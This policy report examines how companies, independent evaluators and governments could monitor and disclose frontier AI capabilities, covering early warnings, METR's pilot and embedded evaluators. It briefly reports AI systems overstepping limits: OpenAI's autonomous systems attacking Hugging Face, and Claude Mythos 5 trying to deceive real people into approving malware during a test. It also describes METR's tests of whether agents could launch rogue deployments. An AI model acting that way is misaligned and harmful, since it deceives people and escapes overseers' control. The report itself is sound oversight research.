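A company can see its own research better than any outsider can. It could use its logs to count the experiments its agents ran yesterday, and its staff can explain an odd result. But outsiders have to wait for the company to publish its data, which can take weeks. Anthropic released its July computing figures 59 days after the week they covered.

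The company also has an interest in the result. Toner and colleagues say that voluntary disclosure tends to be patchy because collecting the data takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may choose figures that attract investors. Outsiders can't correct for bias by adjusting the number up or down, because the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A high automation figure could impress investors, and it supported the call for a coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive had made days earlier. But it could bring the company closer to the threshold in its own safety policy.

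They could audit some figures much more easily than others.

| Figure | What an auditor would need | What would still be a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing allocation | Logs of jobs on the company's chips, compared with its chip purchases and power use | Which jobs count as safety research |
| Pretraining loss | The model's word probabilities on a text the auditor chose | How much the loss matters after later training |
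| AI-written code | The code's history, with a record of who or what wrote each change | Whether the code was useful |
| Number of experiments | Job logs | What counts as one experiment |
| Share of work AI leads | A random sample of the original work records | Whether AI or a person led |
| Staff estimates | Permission to run the survey | Whether staff can judge their own speed |

Computing power is the best place to start. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor should choose which week to examine, so that the company can't pick a flattering one.

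Checking the 26% figure would take more work, but one person could rate 400 randomly chosen tasks in under two weeks, at ten minutes a task. The standard error would be about 2.2 points. Having two people rate the same tasks independently would also show how often they disagreed about who led. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these measures, which would give them the access they need.

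RAND proposes that companies use shared formats to track how far AI automates their research, while outside organisations test what the models can do. This division makes sense because only the company can keep a continuous record of its research, but outsiders can repeat a capability test if they have access to the model. Companies should still report their own test scores, since these may be the first sign of a dangerous ability, but governments should not have to rely on them alone.

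## Who is told the results, and when

The operator of a monitoring program has to decide who should see the test results. A legislator may want to know how fast AI is improving, while an engineer who runs a water system needs to hear within days if a model can break into it. One document can't serve both, so the operator needs to produce a public trend, a detailed confidential report and an urgent warning.

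| | Public trend | Confidential report | Urgent warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Anyone | Officials responsible for a risk, the company's risk staff, a few outside reviewers | People who can reduce the danger |
| Acceptable delay | Up to 3 months | Up to 3 weeks | 1 to 3 days |
| Detail | Trends by field, with margins of error | Scores by task, test conditions, transcripts, doubts | What the model can do, how sure the testers are, what to do now |
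| Action it should allow | Planning, budgets, laws | Decisions on safeguards, release and further tests | Restricting a model, fixing flaws, alerting others |

No standard sets these delays, but the growth rates discussed earlier suggest rough limits. If ability doubles every four months, the best model could be about 1.7 times as able as a three-month-old trend indicates. A trend that old is still accurate enough for drafting a law. With a three-week delay, the gap is about 13%, which officials can cover with a safety margin.

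Defenders need an urgent warning sooner because they have to act before the ability spreads. With Claude Mythos Preview, a warning on the first day of wide internal use would have given them 42 more days than the restricted release did. A warning this early is based on incomplete tests, so it should include the date by which the testers expect to know more.

### How the early-warning proposal works

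In June 2024, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, published *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. In it, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed that Congress create a system for handling such warnings, to give defenders as much time as possible before a dangerous ability becomes public. They adapted the idea from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before they publish.

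Finders identify the ability and report it to a coordinator. Finders can be a company's own staff, contractors, government testers or independent researchers. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and passes it to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and suppliers of synthetic DNA.

Kraprayoon and colleagues would place the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. They estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. With 1,000 reports, it would have less than four working days of staff time for each. Each type of risk would have a working group run by a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. Threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

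Companies would have to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A report would identify the model and list every relevant test, its results, the computing power used and the planned safeguards. Some details, such as the testers' names, could stay with the coordinator or the lead agency. Companies would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because thieves could use them to build a competing system. The plan relied partly on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the division of roles would work under any similar law.

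*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), the longer study behind the proposal, draws on interviews with 66 experts. It explains that the system can gain time only if hostile actors either don't yet know about a dangerous ability or can't get a model that has it. If such abilities are vaguely defined, companies afraid of liability might swamp the coordinator with reports, while others might report too little.

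The following example is invented, including the company, the model and the results. Its outline is adapted from a scenario in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*.

1. **Day 0:** Northmere, an AI company, starts using a new model called Heron internally. A standing monitor's automated screen gives Heron an unusually high score for attacks on industrial control systems.
2. **Day 2:** Testers run ten longer simulations, and Heron takes control of a water plant in seven. The previous model never managed it. The testers report this to the coordinator and note that the simulated plant lacked some of a real plant's defences.
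3. **Day 3:** The coordinator marks the report urgent and sends it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the working group on cyberattacks.
4. **Day 6:** CISA confirms the result and has four other companies' best models take the same test. One succeeds once in ten attempts, so the ability may already be spreading.
5. **Day 8:** Northmere limits Heron to 20 employees, who use it to look for flaws in common control equipment. CISA passes the flaws to the equipment makers without naming the model.
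6. **Day 70:** The makers release fixes, and CISA tells water companies to install them within 30 days.
7. **Day 100:** The monitor adds Heron's result to the public trend.

The defenders in this example act quickly. If the water companies took nine months to install the fixes and an open-weight model gained the ability after seven, attackers would have two months to exploit the flaws. Faster testing could shorten that period by only a few days.

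Kraprayoon and colleagues describe their system as a "fire alarm" for large jumps in ability. They suggest it could later grow into continuous monitoring, which would let agencies follow gradual gains as well. A standing monitor would be one more finder in their plan, with the advantage of already having earlier results to compare.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet was weaker than people had thought. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

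The public had first heard of the matter three days earlier, when the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government networks, announced with two other agencies that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to newer standards, which can withstand quantum computers, and published guidance for doing so.

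*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. On 3 December, the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but declined to name the algorithms.

It is unclear how long the public waited to be told. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that companies and officials had been discussing the subject privately since the summer, which ended ten weeks before the announcement. But the early talks may have been about the models' general progress rather than these particular weaknesses.

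Secrecy did not prevent alarm. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, described a weekend of speculation in late November. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, felt it necessary to say that it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat. The official announcement then caused confusion. Anthropic had published separate research on the newer standards two days earlier, and the NSA gave so little detail that readers could not tell whether its warning concerned that research. Whitehouse had to explain that it did not. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' assurances that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

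Anthropic had been more open earlier in the year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how the company told the designers of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, in June about an attack on it. Anthropic also gave US government and industry partners advance copies of its research, then published the full results. This was much safer than publishing a weakness in widely used cryptography, because HAWK was still a candidate for adoption.

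A standing monitor might not have found the December weaknesses any sooner, because they were new discoveries and routine tests mostly use problems with known answers. But it could have tracked the models' general skill at finding such weaknesses. In July, Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, drew attention to a benchmark of 191 tasks on which language models were doing increasingly well. Regularly publishing the trend in results from tests like these could have given organisations a reason to hurry months earlier, without identifying any particular weakness.

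The monitor would probably have been more useful after the discovery. Officials with current results for other models could have estimated how soon another developer might find the same thing. The first developer's head start may be short, since two companies found weaknesses independently, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. The monitor's records would also show what each party learned and when. An operator could keep those dates confidential until people had replaced the vulnerable systems, then release them so outsiders could judge whether the delay was reasonable.

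Anthropic and OpenAI say they came forward, so a monitor would have added less here than at a company that stayed silent.

### Arguments for and against publishing results

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey and found leading wording and a missing answer that the company had overlooked. Far fewer people can check a confidential report, and the company may also use its contract with the evaluator to redact parts of it.

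Publication also reaches defenders who were left off the distribution list. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a government ministry but have no contact with the coordinator. And as the November rumours showed, people who suspect a danger will speculate about it if nobody gives them reliable information.

However, attackers can learn from a published result that a dangerous ability is now possible and which company's model is worth stealing. Publishing the test tasks as evidence would also spoil them for later rounds, so RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that evaluators keep some tests under strict access controls. Detailed rankings could also intensify competition, since a company that sees a rival's unreleased model pull ahead may cut its own safety tests short to catch up.

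These objections are strong against publishing a specific flaw, a set of private tasks or the scores of one company's internal model, but much weaker against publishing a general trend, because attackers can already learn roughly how fast hacking ability is growing by using released models. Hiding a result also protects few people once defenders have fixed the flaw or anyone can download a model with the same ability. The best default is therefore to publish the trend and keep dangerous details confidential until a stated date, when somebody has to justify any further delay.

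### Ways to publish part of a result

An operator could release every result after a fixed delay, such as 90 days. The delay has to apply to reassuring results too, because if the operator held back only alarming scores, a missing score would reveal that something was wrong.

It could also publish bands, such as "low", "moderate" and "high", instead of exact scores. Bands give companies less reason to compete over small differences, but they make results near a boundary look more certain than they are. If the "high" band starts at 60 and the test has a standard error of 3 points, a model with a true score of 58 has about a 25% chance of being rated "high". Bands can also hide a steady rise in scores until a model crosses a boundary.

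An industry-wide average conceals which company each score came from, but it can also hide a model that scores far above the rest. If three companies score 10 and a fourth scores 50, the average is 20. Publishing the highest score without naming the company would avoid this, though competitors might guess whose it was.

Companies can produce a total without showing anyone their individual figures. Suppose three companies want to report the total number of serious software flaws their internal models found last month. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, then sends one part to each of three independent organisations, X, Y and Z.

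| Company | True figure | Part sent to X | Part sent to Y | Part sent to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 50 | −61 | 23 |
| B | 30 | −14 | 80 | −36 |
| C | 18 | 7 | −25 | 36 |
| Total | 60 | 43 | −6 | 23 |

X, Y and Z publish only their own totals, which add up to the correct answer (43 − 6 + 23 = 60). None of them has seen a company's true figure. The method fails if X, Y and Z share what they received. With so few companies, A and B could also work out C's figure by subtracting their own from the total. The method can't detect a company that enters a false number, so an auditor would still have to check some of the original records.

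### Agreeing on the response in advance

A warning achieves little if the people who receive it don't know how to respond. In December, the NSA could tell operators what to do without describing the weaknesses, because replacement standards already existed and an executive order in June had called for a faster move to them.

Even so, organisations without access to the details can't easily tell how much to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain's cyber agency kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems.

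Defences against other dangers may have no replacement ready. If a model learned to design harmful DNA sequences that suppliers' screening misses, a vague warning would not help suppliers who had no better method, and a detailed warning could help an attacker. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, made the same point about encryption: "Have Plan B and Plan C ready before Plan A breaks" (post quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*).

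Vaikuntanathan is one of 21 members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which advises on how to disclose a break and communicate with the people it affects. The group became publicly known only three days before the NSA's announcement. Otto noted that the group had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

A plan made in advance can match the response to the strength of the evidence. If a precaution costs c and would prevent harm worth h when the warning is true, it is worth taking when the chance that the warning is true exceeds

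c / h.

Suppose restricting a model for two weeks would cost $20 million and could prevent $1 billion in damage. The restriction would be worthwhile if the warning had more than a 2% chance of being true. Abandoning the model, at a cost of $400 million, would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 40%. Officials could therefore restrict the model after an alarming screen and wait for the full test before considering anything more drastic.

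The plan should also name who can order each step and who can lift it. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause their work on breaking encryption. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed such accounts. With a published procedure, outsiders would have known who could request a pause, on what evidence and for how long, though not what had happened in private.

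## Independent evaluators as the provider

An independent evaluator could give every leading company the same tests and compare their internal models, which no company can do for its rivals. The closest attempt so far is a pilot that METR ran in early 2026.

### METR's pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

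METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. To judge this, it measured what the agents could do, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), an update for donors. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse on tasks that needed strategic judgement or stealth.

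METR assessed whole companies instead of single releases, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This approach suits models that companies use internally. For example, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview eight days after METR's assessment window began. An evaluator who waited for a release would have had no reason to look at that model until April.

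But the pilot was slow. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed, and tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. Suppose the next window closes nine months after the first and the report again takes two months. A model that crossed a threshold just after the first window could improve for 11 months before the public heard about it. If its ability doubled every four months, it would by then be 6.7 times the threshold. The pilot is therefore a better template for a monitor's occasional deep assessments than for its frequent tests.

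The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could leave any time before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public that it had left.

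Companies that withdraw silently can distort the record even if every published finding is accurate. Suppose 20 of every 100 company assessments contained an alarming finding and the companies withdrew from half of those. Readers would see 10 alarming assessments out of 90, or 11% instead of 20%.

METR admits that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, which influenced its decision to offer silent exits and made it less willing to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these disclosures make the report easier to interpret. But a capability monitor would have to publish some comparisons, or at least the highest score, because it should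 detect when one company pulls ahead.

### The September promises

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for embedded evaluators. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

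Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The paper adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. These are strong reasons to embed people who investigate misconduct by models, but weaker reasons to embed people who measure capabilities, since a company could send checkpoints to a remote tester automatically. An embedded evaluator would still help by checking which internal model is strongest and learning how the company's staff get the best results from it.

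More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. It sets five conditions:

1. **Independence:** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
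2. **Different viewpoints:** Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency:** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
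4. **Protection from retaliation:** A company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them, and their funding continues.
5. **Access:** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff one-to-one.

Several signatories lead or work for organisations that evaluate AI, including Artificial Analysis, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. These organisations could gain work if companies followed the letter's recommendations, though its rules would bind the evaluators too.

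The letter cites AEF-1, the same forum's standard for the minimum operating conditions of outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce adopted it early. If an evaluator reports its terms in the same format every time, readers can see whether a company has tightened them between rounds.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, was also working with SecureBio, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR had sent six evaluators and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six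 METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require some redactions.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how quickly the terms changed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic redacted nothing. For the section on automated research, METR had much deeper access and could disclose whether redactions affected its findings. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

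METR was therefore able to disagree with its host in public. But Anthropic heavily redacted the companion study of its research, which suggests that the new terms do more to protect an evaluator's ability to publish its conclusions than its ability to publish the supporting evidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The published terms differ considerably.

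| Evaluator and host | Team or period | Limits on publication | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Anthropic can redact non-public information | Whether redactions affected the findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit the conclusions |
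| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, tests and internal use. Apollo Research considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential. It needs that right because it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

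Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but also finds that the access falls short of what Altman pledged. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

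These pilots also do little for capability monitoring. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards, not the full range of its models' capabilities. Transluce will be able to use at least one internal-only model, but it will be barred from publishing those results, which a monitor would need to report. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the complete findings. That may improve the company's own decisions, but governments and rivals won't learn from it how capable the model is.

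### From access to evidence

A week after the open letter, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the problem of how to make the results of such access useful. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and still publish a conclusion that nobody can check. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise thinks that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access (EconoTimes).

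Cotra (2026) discusses the risk of losing control of AI in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. If they publish it, other scientists can form their own views, competitors can learn which safety methods work, and outsiders can tell a competent evaluator from one that is merely friendly to the company. She concedes that staff shortages and trade secrets will always keep some of the evidence private. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

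Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a different design, in which developers make specific safety claims and embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

The two approaches conflict less over capabilities than over alignment, because capability claims can be precise. Suppose a company claims that its model succeeds in at most 10% of attempts at a set of hacking tasks, with a budget of $50 per attempt. If an evaluator runs 50 independent attempts and the model succeeds in 12, the result is more than three standard errors above the claimed maximum. The company would have to explain the difference or withdraw the claim. The evaluator could publish the score and the method while keeping the tasks private.

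Such a test needs only remote access to the right model. But for a question such as how much AI has sped up a company's research, most of the evidence is internal, and redactions can leave readers with little to rely on except the evaluator's judgement.

### AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much of a conclusion rests on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. Unlike Access Levels, which describe what a tester can use, they describe how far others can trust the conclusion. Brundage heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on how to audit AI companies.

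At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the most advanced practice as of January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors verify continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

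METR's pilot shares some features of AAL-2, since it covered whole companies and used a lot of private information. But METR relied on the companies to identify their strongest models, so it could not rule out that a company had withheld a better one.

Even with good records, it is difficult to rule out the use of undeclared models. Suppose a company ran 1,000 large computing jobs in a month, and ten of them used a model it had not declared. An auditor who inspected 100 jobs at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Inspecting 200 would raise the chance to about 89%. The auditor would also need a way to confirm that the list of jobs was complete, which is part of the reason the highest level cannot yet be achieved.

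A capability monitor can test every declared model now, without waiting for AAL-4, and state plainly that it depends on the company's declaration. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after major events, and automated checks of whatever changes quickly. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A capability score could have an expiry date and also expire immediately if the company gives the model substantially better tools.

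### Who pays the evaluator

The most obvious way for a company to influence an evaluator is to pay it. METR avoids this by relying on donors, whose support helped it hire more researchers between March and June 2026. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and temporary workspace.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If a significant part of that work involved business with Anthropic, the partnership would break the open letter's first condition. There is a similar concern about Goodfire. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for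 more than $5 billion. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

An evaluator could also draw money from a pooled levy or from insurers.

| Source of money | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | AI companies can't cut them off | Donors can, and income doesn't grow with the number of models |
| Fees from each company | Income grows with the work | The evaluator may soften its findings to keep a customer |
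| A levy on all companies | No single company can stop the payments | Somebody has to set the levy and choose the evaluators |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about losses they have insured |

An insurer can gain far less from better tests than the public does. Suppose a model could cause a $100 billion disaster and its developer is insured for $1 billion. If better tests cut the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%, they would save the insurer $5 million a year on average and society $500 million. The insurer would not pay $10 million for those tests, even though they would be worth far more than that to society. Insurers could still be good customers for tests of common, moderate risks, such as an AI agent damaging a client's data.

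A levy fits continuous monitoring best, because it provides a steady income that doesn't depend on any one company's approval. A monitor with 40 staff costing $400,000 each and a $4 million computing budget would need $20 million a year. If the leading companies together spent $200 billion a year on computing, a levy of 0.01% of that spending would cover it. But companies could leave a voluntary levy after a bad result, so they would have to commit for several years at a time.

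### Who chooses the evaluator

Even if evaluators are paid from a neutral source, the results can be biased if the company chooses who examines it. Suppose five honest evaluators would give the same model different scores, with a standard deviation of 10 points, because they use different tools and tasks. If the company knew their habits and always chose the one likely to report the lowest score for a dangerous ability, the published score would be about 12 points too low on average, even though no evaluator had done anything wrong.

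An experiment on pollution shows how much these arrangements can matter. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some measurements repeated to check them. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

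Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment method. AI evaluators also publish under their own names and have reputations to protect, which may make them less likely to falsify a result. But the remedy suits capability tests well. An operator could assign evaluators to companies at random and have a second evaluator repeat a sample of tests on the same checkpoint. Random assignment would be harder for investigations that need rare expertise, because only one or two organisations may be able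 to do them.

### Contracts and careers

An evaluator that takes no money from a company still depends on it for access. A reader replying to *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* considered the fear of losing access a much better criticism of evaluators than their personal ties to companies. METR's account of its pilot supports this view, because METR took no payment but still made concessions to preserve its relationships. A company that can end an agreement at any time can discourage criticism even without a veto.

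A better contract would run for a fixed period, require notice and reasons for ending it early, and let the evaluator publish those reasons. Transluce has part of this protection because it can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board-level safety committee, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined only after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

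These ties don't show that any finding was wrong, and people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a company next year may hesitate to embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between evaluators and AI companies, in either direction. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors also cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods. METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports.

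Waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of experts. A rule that barred new evaluators only from assessing their former employers would shrink it less, because they could assess other companies in the meantime.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

Running tests takes fewer people than investigating companies does. Under the staffing assumptions used earlier for thorough tests, quarterly rounds take about one full-time person per model. If a monitor followed two internal models at each of six companies, it would need about twelve people for those rounds, plus staff to write tasks, maintain software and analyse results. An organisation of 40 people could probably do this.

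Investigations are much more demanding. To repeat METR's 11-week study of Anthropic every quarter at four companies, an evaluator would need 44 team-weeks per 13-week quarter, or four full-time teams. If three organisations each placed six people at each of six companies, as the open letter's call for several viewpoints might require, the field would need 108 embedded evaluators.

There could be enough money to hire that many people. If Anthropic and Accenture together invested $400 million a year, it would pay for 1,000 people at $400,000 each. But few people know how to get the best performance from a new model or recognise when it has cheated. Brundage and colleagues list growing the profession quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems. Large consulting firms can hire faster than non-profits, but their staff may have less experience with frontier models. Eric Syphard,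 who leads AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and leave out, for example, how often a model writes vulnerable software.

Shared software can reduce the work. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations, and at least one government unit can use it. AI agents can also run more of the routine tests, but experts still have to check the agents' work for errors like the one GPT-6 Astra made in Epoch AI's trial.

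The field could therefore probably staff quarterly capability tests at the leading companies within a year, if the companies provided access. It does not yet have enough experienced people to investigate continuously inside all of them, so an operator should automate the screening tests first and send investigators where a score is surprising or a company's explanation is hard to believe.

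## Governments as the provider

A government can legally require a company to let it test internal models, whereas an independent evaluator needs the company's consent. A government can also stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. In December 2026, however, the main government testers in the UK and the US still relied on voluntary access, and the EU had only recently gained the power to require access.

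### What only a state can supply

A law could require every developer above a certain size to register, declare its internal models and let inspectors test them. Registration would solve the circular problem that Kwon and Casper identified, because regulators would know which companies to ask.

Companies could still lie, so the penalty has to be large enough to deter them. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, its law on frontier AI. If a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue committed one violation by hiding a model, and regulators had a 50% chance of finding out, its expected fine would be at most $500,000. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of yearly worldwide revenue, which would raise the expected fine to as much as $150 million.

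Some tests also depend on government secrets. A private tester can't reliably grade a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon, because many of the correct answers are classified. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported in August 2026 that Rep. Celeste Maloy had introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would direct the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced models for nuclear risks.

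A government can fund a monitor for years without asking AI companies for money, and it can act on the results. The US government's June order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, whereas an evaluator such as METR could only have published a warning.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI opened in 2023 as part of the UK's science ministry. By 2025, it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In December 2025, it published its first report on trends in frontier AI, based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about 10% in early 2024. The length of the hacking tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

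This is close to what a public monitor would produce, but such a report can go out of date quickly. With the eight-month doubling time, the length would grow 2.8-fold in a year. If the doubling time then fell to four months, the length would grow eightfold in a year.

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so Anthropic could release Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without AISI testing it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in the UK that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, but when it stated that METR had tested Mythos 5.1, it didn't explain why it had left AISI out.

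Anthropic's decision came soon after an accident at AISI. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model tried to trick real people into approving malware for open-source software. Neither Semafor nor Transformer connects the two events, but the accident shows that government testers need the same strict isolation as private ones.

### The US center and its unpublished framework

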